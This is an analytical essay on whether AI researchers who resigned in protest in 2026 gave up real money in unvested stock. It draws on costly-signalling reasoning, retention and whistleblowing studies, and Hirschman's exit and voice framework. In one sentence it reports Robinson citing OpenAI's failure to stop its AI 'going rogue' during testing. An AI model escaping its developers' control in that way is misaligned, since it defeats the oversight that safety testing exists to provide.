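Coxon mentioned the forfeited stock to answer the suspicion that AI companies and their staff exaggerate the technology's dangers to make their products seem powerful. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This argument is about conflict of interest, so it would hold equally well if the stock had been worth very little. It is incomplete, though, because he still owned stock in OpenAI and so had a financial interest in how people judge the industry. If alarming statements about AI raise valuations, his could have raised OpenAI's. If they lead to restrictions,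 such as the pause in AI development that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed when endorsing Coxon's concerns, his OpenAI stock would probably lose value. The second outcome seems more likely after a warning of this kind, so he probably put his OpenAI stock at risk too.

### Other resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had resigned seven months earlier, on February 9. In a letter he shared with colleagues and then posted on X, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says he never specified why he was leaving. He was worried about several crises besides AI and planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. His departure is a doubtful case of resigning in protest, because in the letter he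 objected to pressures on people's values but didn't identify anything Anthropic had done wrong.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was much more specific when she announced her resignation that Wednesday in a New York Times essay objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig thought the company would not keep these promises because a business that depends on advertising has "strong incentives to override its own rules". She also feared that OpenAI could manipulate people using the large amount of personal information they had given ChatGPT.

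Neither Entrepreneur nor Tech Brew gives the two researchers' length of service or mentions their stock. Both probably left some behind, because stock makes up so much of the pay at these companies, but it is unclear whether the amount was large. OpenAI had dropped its vesting cliff by the time Hitzig resigned, so she was less likely than Coxon to lose stock for work already done.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI became public on October 3, when The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the framework it uses to assess dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening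 its safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Neither news story mentions Robinson's stock, but his length of service allows a rough estimate. If he had a single standard grant, he would have vested seven-eighths of it and forfeited the rest. If the share price had risen tenfold since OpenAI set the size of the grant, the forfeited eighth would have been worth more than the whole grant was at the start. He may also have had top-up grants, or instalments still to come from OpenAI's August 2025 special award.

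The record for Google is unclear. Mills contrasted Coxon with other researchers, "particularly from Google", who had resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested", though the vesting is a guess. The link for the Google departures goes to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), which covers Shazeer's and Jumper's moves to rival companies and doesn't name anyone who left over safety.

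Several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned that year over a different issue, a contract Google signed in April that let the Pentagon use the company's AI for any lawful purpose, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). One was Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had tried and failed to get safeguards put in place, as the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) notes. Another was René Mayrhofer, who was Android's director of security and not an AI researcher. His farewell note also accused Google of quietly dropping its climate goals, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026).

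Turner gives his own account in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), which includes a photograph of the view from his desk there in March 2024, so he had worked at the company for about two years or longer. He doesn't mention stock, but he does say how long he would otherwise have stayed, which most accounts leave out. He had been thinking about leaving since February and thought he would have remained "a few more months" if Google had refused the contract. By the forfeiture formula, resigning therefore cost him only the stock that would have vested in those months, however large his unvested balance was. He may have lost more in salary. He contacted no competing companies, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay.

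| Person | Employer | Stated reason | Length of service | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Companies racing to build superintelligence | Four months | None vested, grant value undisclosed, OpenAI stock kept |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Difficulty of acting on one's values, no specific complaint | Not in the two news accounts | No information |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Not in the two news accounts | No information |
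| David Robinson | OpenAI | Reliance on trial and error | Three and a half years | No information, but most of a first grant had probably vested |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Pentagon contract | About two years or longer | No information, but he expected to stay only a few more months |
| René Mayrhofer | Google | Pentagon contract and abandoned climate goals | Not in the news account | No information |

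Coxon is the only one of the six whose loss of stock is documented, and its value has not been published. Ranking the six by financial sacrifice would therefore be guesswork.

### The costly-signal argument

A commenter on Turner's essay wrote that one of the most important things to notice in life is when people pay "zero cost for their signaling of moral principle". Economists and biologists study this idea as *costly signalling*. An action is good evidence of a hidden quality if people without that quality would lose too much by taking it.

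Applied to a protest resignation, the argument has four premises:

1. The person chose to leave.
2. They knew how much stock they would lose.
3. The loss mattered to them, allowing for the money they already had and anything they expected to gain.
4. People who sincerely object to their employer's conduct are much more likely to accept such a loss than people who don't.

If all four are true, seeing someone accept the loss should make an observer more confident that the objection is sincere. Sincere here means that the person left mainly because of the stated objection and did not use it as cover for some other main reason, such as boredom or a wish for attention.

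Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much more confident the observer should become:

> odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of sincere critics who would give up the stock ÷ share of insincere critics who would)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of sincere critics and 5% of insincere ones would give up the stock. Seeing someone give it up would then multiply the odds of sincerity by 12 (60 divided by 5). Seeing someone wait for it to vest would instead divide the odds of sincerity by about 2.4, because 40% of sincere critics and 95% of insincere ones would wait.

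| Probability of sincerity beforehand | After the person gives up the stock | After the person waits for the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 4% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |
| 80% | 98% | 63% |

After the forfeiture, an observer who gave a critic a 50% chance of being sincere raises that to 92%, while a sceptic who began at 10% reaches only 57%. Someone already confident of the critic's sincerity learns little from the forfeiture. J. Nathan Matias, who knows Robinson personally, called him one of the "most principled, and most pragmatic" people he knew and treated his departure as a serious warning for that reason. Matias (2026) did not mention money, and a reader who trusts his judgement of Robinson's character hardly needs to know how much stock Robinson forfeited.

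### What the forfeiture pays for

The multiplier of 12 depends on insincere critics being very unlikely to give up stock. One obvious reason to doubt this is that almost everyone who quits one of these companies forfeits unvested stock, whatever their reason for leaving. A researcher who quits from exhaustion after four months loses exactly what Coxon lost. If that researcher then claims to have left over safety, the claim costs no additional stock.

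Forfeiting unvested stock is evidence that someone wanted to leave badly enough to give up the money, but it is weaker evidence of their reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 was better evidence of his reasons, because he could have left and kept his vested stock by agreeing not to criticise the company.

The date of departure can supply some of the missing information. Most people who are merely tired of a job can last two more months for an unusually large payment, so researchers who quit just before a vesting cliff should be more likely to have an urgent reason than those who quit just after one. That reason could be a family illness or an intolerable manager rather than a moral objection, so an observer also has to consider whether the person's account fits what they did before and after. Turner's account does. He spent months trying to change Google's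 policy and wrote a 25-page proposal for restrictions on military contracts, partly during his own holiday, then resigned when the company signed without those restrictions. That work, which his essay describes in detail, is better evidence of his sincerity than a forfeiture of unknown size could be.

### Existing wealth and later rewards

A given sum is a smaller sacrifice for a richer person. Forfeiting $500,000 may cost a researcher with $100,000 in savings the chance to buy a home, but it may not change the spending of one who already has $10 million in vested stock. The richer researcher is more likely to accept the loss whether or not the objection is sincere, so accepting it is weaker evidence of sincerity. If 90% of sincere critics and 30% of insincere ones would give up the stock, doing so multiplies the odds of sincerity by 3 instead of 12, which raises an even chance to only 75%.

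This matters for Coxon because of his OpenAI stock. Going by OpenAI's average stock pay, someone who had worked there for a couple of years could plausibly own several million dollars' worth, though a company-wide average is a poor guide to one person's holding. Coxon had already left OpenAI when it held a buyback in August 2026, a month before he resigned from Anthropic. There is no report of whether he was eligible or sold any shares. Giving up his Anthropic stock would have been easier if he had sold enough to live on for years, and harder if he still couldn't sell his OpenAI shares, since he may then have had little ready money.

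Turner reasoned similarly about Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whom he hoped to persuade to threaten resignation over the Pentagon contract. Dean already had "who-knows-how-much money" and could have worked for any technology company in the world, so Turner thought the financial cost of leaving would not deter him much. Turner still regarded a resignation by Dean as a mark of principle, because Dean would be giving up a position he had built over decades. For very wealthy people, losing influence and status may be a more meaningful sacrifice than losing money. Dean left in August but hasn't publicly connected his departure with the contract.

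A resignation can also bring rewards that offset the lost stock. Coxon's announcement post had more than 115 million views within two days, and Hitzig and Robinson published their criticisms in two of the best-known publications in the United States. Such attention can lead to paid speaking, a book or a job at an organisation that campaigns on AI safety.

An insincere critic who resigned for the rewards of fame would have to expect them beforehand, and fame is hard to predict. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $500,000 and sees a one-in-twenty chance that fame will bring in an extra $2 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so on average the researcher loses $400,000. Someone who values attention for its own sake might still resign insincerely, but most resignation posts attract very little attention.

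A job offer arranged before leaving is a more serious objection. A researcher with an offer worth $600,000 more than staying still gains $100,000 after losing the stock. Turner said that people who leave a leading AI laboratory often join another and "usually rack up a huge bonus that way". Where someone went next is therefore better evidence for judging a resignation than how many followers they gained. Turner had no job, and Sharma said he would study poetry, which is unlikely to make him rich. On this test, Sharma's resignation looks more convincing than those of people with clearer complaints, although plans announced on the last day of a job often change.

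### Sincerity and accuracy

Even proof that a critic is sincere would not show that they are right. Suppose a warning is 20% likely to be correct whether or not the person giving it is sincere. An observer who becomes certain that the person is sincere should still put the chance at 20%.

Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This combines a report of what his colleagues believe with their prediction about AI. Outsiders can't easily check what researchers privately believe, so they have to rely on Coxon's honesty, and his willingness to lose money is relevant to judging it. Whether the prediction comes true depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, and a researcher's sincerity doesn't settle either question.

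Robinson's criticism relies more on what he saw. He oversaw 12 launch reports and was in a position to know how carefully OpenAI had prepared each one. If he is honest, his statement that the company was not taking enough care is informative, although his former colleagues might disagree about how much care is enough. Evidence that he gave up a lot of stock would strengthen his testimony. Documents or another witness would also strengthen it, and would bear on the facts directly.

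Giving up stock is also weak evidence of danger. It can look like a bet against the company by someone with inside knowledge, much like an executive's sale of shares, but by the same logic the thousands of Anthropic employees who stayed were betting on it. Both inferences are weak because Coxon may have left after weighing the same facts differently, and those who stayed had pay and friendships to consider as well as the company's prospects. Some of them also shared his fears. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly told Coxon that he was correct.

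### People who wait for their stock to vest

Even if giving up stock is a sign of sincerity, waiting for it doesn't show that someone is insincere. Mills's comparison between Coxon and the Google researchers encourages the opposite conclusion without stating it. Under the invented numbers, which favour the costly-signal argument, 40% of sincere critics would wait. An observer who thought a person equally likely to be sincere or insincere should therefore still give them a 30% chance of sincerity after seeing them wait.

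The real share of sincere people who wait could be much higher, because people can have many respectable reasons to wait. A parent may need the money for a child's care. Someone who plans to leave the industry for a charity may need savings to live on a much lower salary, and a researcher who wants to criticise several AI companies may need enough money to do without a job at any of them. In such cases, waiting for the stock makes the later criticism possible. Others may think staying another two months will do more good than harm, particularly if they are in the middle of a safety project.

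If only 30% of sincere critics would give up the stock, rather than 60%, waiting is very weak evidence of insincerity. Then 70% of sincere critics and 95% of insincere ones would wait, so seeing a critic wait lowers a 50% chance of sincerity only to 42%. Giving up the stock is still fairly strong evidence of sincerity, because sincere critics are six times as likely as insincere ones to do it.

Observers also rarely know who has waited for stock to vest before leaving. Vesting dates are private, and one can happen to fall within an ordinary notice period. Mayrhofer announced his resignation in June and, according to Turner, was expected to serve out his notice until August. If some of his stock vested in those weeks, it would be wrong to conclude that he had delayed leaving to collect it.

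The distinction between leaving before and after stock vests is also less sharp than it seems. Yearly top-up grants keep some stock unvested at all times, so a Google researcher who resigned after many years might have collected a great deal of stock and still forfeited a substantial amount. Mills's "presumably after their stock vested" could be true of the stock the researcher collected but leave out what they forfeited.

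### The people who stayed

The public record of protest resignations includes only people who left despite the cost and explained why. People who stayed because of the cost are hard to identify, though they would reveal the most about how stock pay affects decisions to resign.

Suppose 100 employees at one company think its conduct is bad enough to justify resigning. Ten resign publicly, 20 leave without explanation and 70 stay, 35 of whom would have left if they had not had unvested stock. The stock therefore kept 35 people from leaving, more than the 30 who left. A journalist who interviewed only the ten public critics might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that money doesn't keep people from acting on their principles, because all ten had been willing to forfeit stock.

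More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. Turner, who signed it, knew of only one other person who had left over Google's Pentagon contract. He can't have known about everyone, and Axios refers to multiple resignations, but even ten would be less than 2% of the signatories. Many of the others probably disagreed with the contract but didn't think it was worth resigning over, and some may have hoped to influence how Google carried it out. Unvested stock must have affected a few of them, but we can't tell from these numbers how many.

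People who stay for the money have little reason to say so, because the admission is embarrassing and risks annoying colleagues and managers. They may not even recognise the motive in themselves, since it is more comfortable to believe they are staying to improve the company from within. Turner criticised the idea that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, could restrain Google by keeping a say in its decisions. He listed equity among the influences on someone in that position, along with friendships at work and a sense of identity tied to the company. Outsiders cannot separate these influences, and the person may find it hard too.

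Some potential resignations may end in a private negotiation. Turner imagined several senior researchers agreeing to quit together if Google signed the contract. In his hypothetical scenario, Pichai could offer the most senior of them a retention bonus of $15 million each, and once a few had accepted, the others would lose confidence in the plan and stay. If something like this happened, the public would not see the threat or the payment.

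The closest thing to evidence about those who stayed is usually an outsider's interpretation of how a whole group behaved. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, a Sherwood News column argued that the vast majority of employees had shown they preferred a conventional start-up, partly for its commercial prospects, to the cautious organisation the board had in mind. That may well be right, but employees could also have supported Altman because they liked him or thought the board had behaved badly.

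These missing people also make the numbers in the costly-signal argument unreliable. In the example, 60% of sincere critics would give up their stock, but no one can measure that share without counting the sincere critics who stayed and kept theirs. If the true share were 10%, and the share of insincere critics were still 5%, giving up stock would only double the odds that a critic was sincere. Keeping it would be almost no evidence of insincerity, because 90% of sincere critics and 95% of insincere ones would keep theirs.

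## Studies of whether unvested stock keeps employees in place and quiet

Economists estimate how many people stay in a job for unvested stock by measuring how departures change when stock vests. They have studied chief executives and ordinary employees this way, but not AI researchers. Their results support the claim that unvested stock keeps people from leaving, at least for a time. The evidence that it also keeps people from reporting wrongdoing is weaker.

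### The problem with comparing companies

Simply comparing departure rates at companies that give more or less unvested stock can be misleading, because companies have most reason to give it when they fear losing people. A company whose engineers get constant offers from rivals might use unvested stock to cut its yearly departures from 25% to 15%, while a company with no such rivals might lose 15% without giving any. Someone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the stock had no effect.

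The comparison can also exaggerate the effect by counting people who would have stayed anyway. Those who expect to stay for years have little reason to mind a long vesting schedule, so they may be more likely to accept a job with one. Chen (2025) points out in *Employee Stock Options*, a literature review for a Swedish government agency, that stock-heavy pay also attracts people who are optimistic about the company or comfortable with risk.

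A fairer test would look at companies that removed vesting for a reason unrelated to whether their staff wanted to leave. A change in American accounting rules gave hundreds of companies such a reason in 2005 and 2006.

### Executives whose options vested early

American companies could once grant most stock options without recording an expense. In December 2004, the country's accounting standards board ended this with a rule called FAS 123-R. The rule also covered earlier options that had not yet vested, but a company could avoid the charge on those by letting them vest before the rule took effect. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that 723 companies did so. Their chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner on average. A chief executive who left could therefore keep about $0.8 million more in options, roughly a year's worth of stock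 pay.

These companies mostly wanted to protect their reported profits, but they may still have differed from the rest, for example by being short of cash and likely to lose executives anyway. Jochem and colleagues therefore relied on the timing of the rule. Each company's deadline depended on when its accounting year ended, which it had settled long before. A company whose year ended in June had to drop vesting by June 2005 to avoid the charge, while an otherwise identical company whose year ended in May had until May 2006. If vesting keeps executives from leaving, departures should rise first at the June company and about a year later at the May company. Departures were similar in the two groups of companies beforehand, then rose in that order.

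When the share of options that vested early increased by one standard deviation, voluntary departures among chief executives rose from 5% to an estimated 21.2% a year, and departures among a wider group of top executives from 8.8% to an estimated 21.3%. A difference of that size between companies is fairly ordinary.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) also simply compared companies that had dropped vesting with companies that had not. This comparison put the rise in chief executives' departures at only 1.7 percentage points, while the estimate based on the deadlines was 13.1 points. The larger figure applies to companies that the deadline pushed into dropping vesting, where executives may have responded more strongly than executives elsewhere would. It is safer to conclude that a substantial number of executives had been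 waiting for their stock than that dropping vesting generally quadruples departures.

The accounting rule may also have encouraged executives to leave by making them expect smaller option grants, since it made new options more expensive for companies from the same deadlines. But Jochem and colleagues found that pay did not change on average at companies that dropped vesting. Retirement is also an unlikely explanation, because departures rose among chief executives under 55 too. Departures did not rise among outside directors, who held little unvested stock but would probably also have left if these companies had been in trouble.

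### Delayed departures among ordinary employees

At the companies with the earlier deadline, departures rose, then fell back a year later. The rise seems to have come from executives who already wanted to leave and did so once their companies dropped vesting.

Vesting also seems mainly to postpone departures among ordinary employees. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, used employment records from individual workplaces to study companies that granted options widely to their staff. The options typically vested within three years, during which yearly departures fell by about 2% of the workforce. A rise in departures in the fourth year reversed 87% of that reduction.

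Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees leave in a normal year. After such a grant, about 180 would leave in each of the next three years and about 252 in the fourth. Over the four years, the company would lose 792 people instead of 800.

Two findings count against the possibility that employees stayed only because companies made these grants when business was going well and employees were content anyway. First, departures fell only if the stock market had done well since the grant, which is when unvested options are worth most but also when other employers are hiring. Second, departures then rose once the options had probably vested, and general contentment would not explain that timing.

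Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, measured how long employees put off quitting to wait for their options to vest, using records of individual employees whose vesting dates were partly random. Shortly after vesting, option holders quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than usual. If 2% would normally quit in a given month, that means roughly 4% to 7%. The employees had postponed leaving by three to five months. Only voluntary departures followed this pattern, whereas a company event that coincided with vesting, such as a yearly review, would probably have affected dismissals too.

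A delay of a few months may not be typical of AI companies, because their stock usually vests monthly or quarterly after any cliff, so a researcher seldom has a single large vesting date to wait for. Each extra month brings about as much stock as the one before, so there is no obvious time to stop waiting until the grant runs out, and yearly top-ups may keep the stock from running out. Monthly vesting could therefore make it easier to leave on any particular day but still keep people longer overall. None of these studies tests this.

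Stock does much less to keep employees in place once it loses its value. In a study of top American executives between 1996 and 2006 that Boudreau co-wrote, executives were more likely to leave voluntarily when the share price had fallen below their options' exercise price. Many people also leave when their stock might still become valuable. Only about four in ten start-up employees stay long enough to vest their whole first grant, according to Carta's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Make It to Their 4-Year Vesting Date*, though those who don't include people who were laid off.

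Employers behave as if unvested stock helps retain employees. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) reports that when American states adopted a legal doctrine that made it harder for employees to move to rivals, companies there cut option grants to both executives and ordinary staff, and that they increased grants when states abandoned the doctrine. The companies seem to have treated options as a substitute for legal restrictions on leaving.

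### Stock options and reports of fraud

An employee may report wrongdoing without wanting to leave the job, but stock can still discourage reporting in two ways. If the wrongdoing becomes public, the share price may fall, and everyone who holds stock, vested or unvested, would lose money. The company may also fire the whistleblower, who would then lose any unvested stock.

The best-known study, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), examined companies that shareholders had sued over false financial reports. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 companies from 1996 to 2011, according to Posner (2016). While the misreporting continued, these companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at a control group. The misreporting companies' grants had averaged 2.17% before the misreporting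 began and fell to 1.67% after it became public.

Among misreporting companies, option grants during the violation averaged 2.44% of the company's shares where no employee blew the whistle, compared with 1.37% where one did. Call and colleagues argue that managers use options to give employees a reason to keep quiet.

Unlike the accounting-rule study, this one has no outside event that changed some employees' options and left others' alone. False accounts can make a company appear to be growing quickly, and such a company may hire more people and give them more options for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. Fewer employees may also have known about the frauds at companies with no whistleblower. Call and colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone did or didn't report. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard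 Sloan agreed that the evidence was circumstantial and found some of it puzzling.

The sample may also lead to an underestimate of any real effect, because it includes only misreporting that led to a lawsuit. If options kept everyone at a company quiet and nobody discovered the fraud, that company is not in the sample.

Even if options discourage reporting, the finding isn't specific to unvested stock, because a fall in the share price also hurts employees who could leave tomorrow and keep all their stock. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman that links unrestricted stock to less whistleblowing. Faster vesting would therefore remove the risk of forfeiting stock, but employees would still have a financial reason to protect the share price by staying silent.

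### The fear of losing a job

Research on unemployment benefits comes closer to measuring the other reason, the fear of dismissal. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The rise in violations indicates that at least some of the additional complaints were valid.

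Governments don't choose benefit levels at random. A government may raise benefits because the job market has changed, or while also encouraging workers to complain in other ways. But the effect was concentrated at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. A general change in attitudes towards complaining would not obviously produce that pattern.

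Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety, but only where the penalties for employers were strong enough.

Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that many employees don't know that regulators run whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that a regulator would investigate their tip. Some people would therefore probably stay silent even if speaking up had no financial cost.

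### Turnover at AI companies

No public data isolate the effect of vesting on AI staff. The available figures describe how many employees stay at each company, or how many it hires for each one it loses.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. The British data company Zeki Data compared hires with departures among 20,900 AI researchers and engineers at ten companies, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The last column of the table shows whether each company's stock was listed in 2025.

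| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Stock listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | No |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | Yes, through Google's parent company |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | No |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Yes |

Anthropic's retention rate was 13 percentage points higher than OpenAI's, even though both paid staff in valuable private-company stock. This suggests that stock was not the main reason people stayed. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, although it paid them in stock they could sell as soon as it vested. Differences in vesting terms might explain some of this, but so might how people felt about each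 company's work and management.

The number of hires per departure is an even poorer measure of whether people stay. If two companies of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10, even though their employees were equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year and Google DeepMind's by 27%, so part of the difference between their ratios reflects hiring.

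Stock in a rival company can also draw employees away. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues had left partly to get stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They also mentioned cash-heavy offers from other rivals, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, all of which could afford to replace the stock that employees forfeited by leaving.

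A survey could ask people directly whether unvested stock keeps them from leaving or objecting. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has invited staff at six leading AI companies to take an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up. It developed the survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report. The results would be most useful here if they separated the loss of stock from other consequences of dismissal, such as damage to a career or immigration status.

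OpenAI could produce better evidence from its personnel records, because it shortened its vesting cliff in April 2025 and abolished it that December. If the old cliff delayed departures, people who joined in 2023 should have been less likely than usual to quit in their eleventh month and more likely in their thirteenth. People who joined in 2026 should show no such pattern. Comparing both groups with new hires at Anthropic over the same period would help rule out changes in the job market as the explanation.

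### Differences between AI researchers and the people studied

Financially, AI researchers are more like the chief executives in the accounting-rule study than like ordinary employees with options. Those chief executives became much more likely to leave when they could keep an extra $0.8 million, so unvested stock evidently matters even to well-paid people. Stock pay at OpenAI averaged nearly twice that amount per employee in 2025 alone.

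AI researchers have more outside offers than most executives, and a rival's new grant can make up for the stock they forfeit by leaving. Unvested stock may therefore have a fairly weak effect on their departures overall but a strong effect on the small minority of leavers who want to leave the industry. None of the turnover studies separates people who resigned in protest from people who found a better job, so their averages could understate the effect on protest resignations.

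*Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models how one skilled employee's departure can worsen a company's prospects and cause others to leave. Vesting stock can discourage researchers from leaving together because it pays those who stay more when others go, since the stock that leavers forfeit no longer dilutes everyone else's. At a company as large as Anthropic, that reward would be slight. If employees holding a tenth of its 1.03 billion unvested stock units left at once, each remaining share's claim on the company would grow by less than 1%. Even a small fall in the share price after their departure would cancel the gain.

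The findings on whistleblowing apply less well to AI companies because the option study concerned fraud that had already happened, while most researchers who object to their employers' conduct are worried about future harm. False accounts inflate a company's share price, so exposing them predictably lowers it. A warning about what AI might do does not reliably lower the price. Anthropic, for example, went public at a value of about $1.1 trillion ten weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning reached more than 100 million people. A researcher therefore has less reason to keep quiet to protect the share price.

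The risk of dismissal probably matters more. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million by leaving, after counting pay from the next job, and sees a one-in-ten chance of being fired for objecting publicly. The expected cost of objecting is then $200,000. Without unvested stock, it might be close to zero. The nearest comparison in the research is workplace safety complaints, which can also concern harm that hasn't happened yet.

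Unlike people who report a workplace hazard, though, AI researchers often can't take their concerns to a regulator that enforces detailed standards. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious AI risks because they considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). For some of them, having no one with the power to act on a warning may be a bigger obstacle than losing money.

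### When wealth makes leaving easier

A rising share price makes unvested stock harder to give up, but it also makes vested stock more valuable. Employees who become rich this way may be able to afford to resign when they couldn't before.

Suppose a researcher has $100,000 in savings, 20,000 vested shares and 20,000 unvested ones, and spends $100,000 a year. A rise in the share price from $10 to $100 changes the choice of whether to resign as follows, ignoring tax and investment returns.

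| Share price | Unvested stock lost by resigning | Savings and vested stock kept | Years the person could live without pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $200,000 | $300,000 | 3 |
| $100 | $2 million | $2.1 million | 21 |

Resigning at the higher price forfeits stock worth ten times as much. But at that price the researcher could join a charity or campaign unpaid for the rest of a normal career, while at the lower price they would soon need another well-paid job. The higher price therefore gives them more reason to stay if they want to be as rich as possible, but more reason to leave if they mainly want enough money to do something else. The table is based on the researcher being able to sell their vested shares, which may take years at a private company.

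The accounting-rule study doesn't isolate this effect. Early vesting gave executives stock they would have received later if they had stayed, so it mainly removed a reason to stay without making them much richer than they had expected to be. However, Jochem and colleagues suggest that some executives left to take time off, which a large sum of vested stock would make easier. Gong and colleagues found that departures after vesting increased with the value of employees' unexercised options. This fits either explanation, because people with more valuable options had more reason to wait for them and more money to leave with afterwards.

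Anthropic's listing may allow a clearer test. The next large release of staff stock, expected in early 2027, also covers former employees, so nobody needs to stay until then to benefit. If many people leave soon after the release and few of them have just passed a vesting date, they more likely left because they had cash than because they had been waiting for stock to vest. Employers also pay yearly bonuses around that time, so a study would need to check when Anthropic pays its own.

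Cash could also make it easier to object without leaving. A researcher with $2 million in the bank can get by after being fired, much as higher unemployment benefits help an ordinary worker do so. The same sum in locked company stock offers less protection because the researcher can't spend it and its value may fall if the objection succeeds.

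## Leaving in protest or objecting from inside

A researcher with enough savings can afford either to resign or to object at work and risk dismissal. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a company, political party or state they belong to gets worse.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman called leaving an organisation *exit* and trying to change it from inside *voice*. An employee can use voice by complaining to a manager, writing a critical memo or organising a petition.

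When leaving is easy, objections from inside can weaken. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, which remained inefficient even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who minded the poor service most, and would have complained the loudest if they had stayed, had switched to lorries. The railways could manage without their money because the state covered the losses. Public schools can suffer in the same way when the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones.

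Voice also depends on exit, because managers take a complaint more seriously when it comes from someone who might leave. Hirschman therefore thought that voice worked best where people could leave but were slow to do so. *Loyalty*, his term for attachment to the organisation, can have this effect, because loyal members try persuasion first and threaten to leave only if it fails.

Some organisations, such as criminal gangs and totalitarian parties, punish members severely for leaving. Hirschman pointed out that this deprives members of their strongest threat, which is to leave. They may not dare to make the threat, since the organisation might punish that too. Unvested stock is a mild and lawful deterrent by comparison, and employees accept it in return for a chance of great wealth, but it also weakens their threat to leave because they would forfeit the stock.

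Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose actions affect everyone. A customer who changes brands escapes the bad product, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AI could cause human extinction is no safer after resigning. The researcher's reason for leaving must therefore be that it will change what companies do, or that taking part is wrong regardless of the effect.

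### Four choices and their cost in stock

A worried researcher can stay and say nothing, stay and object, leave quietly, or leave and speak out. Let F be the forfeiture cost of leaving and p the chance that objecting leads to dismissal. In the table, p is 10% and F is $2 million, the cost for the researcher who was halfway through a grant after the share price had tripled.

| Choice | Expected cost in stock | Who learns of the objection |
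|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $0 | Nobody |
| Stay and object | pF = $200,000 | Managers and colleagues, sometimes the public |
| Leave quietly | F = $2 million | Managers, if the researcher tells them |
| Leave and speak | F = $2 million | Anyone who pays attention |

An objector has a 10% chance of losing the full $2 million and otherwise loses nothing, so objecting costs $200,000 on average, a tenth as much as leaving. A cautious person would consider that risk worse than a certain loss of $200,000. Managers can also punish an objector without dismissing them. If objecting creates a 20% chance of losing a $500,000 top-up grant, it costs another $100,000 on average.

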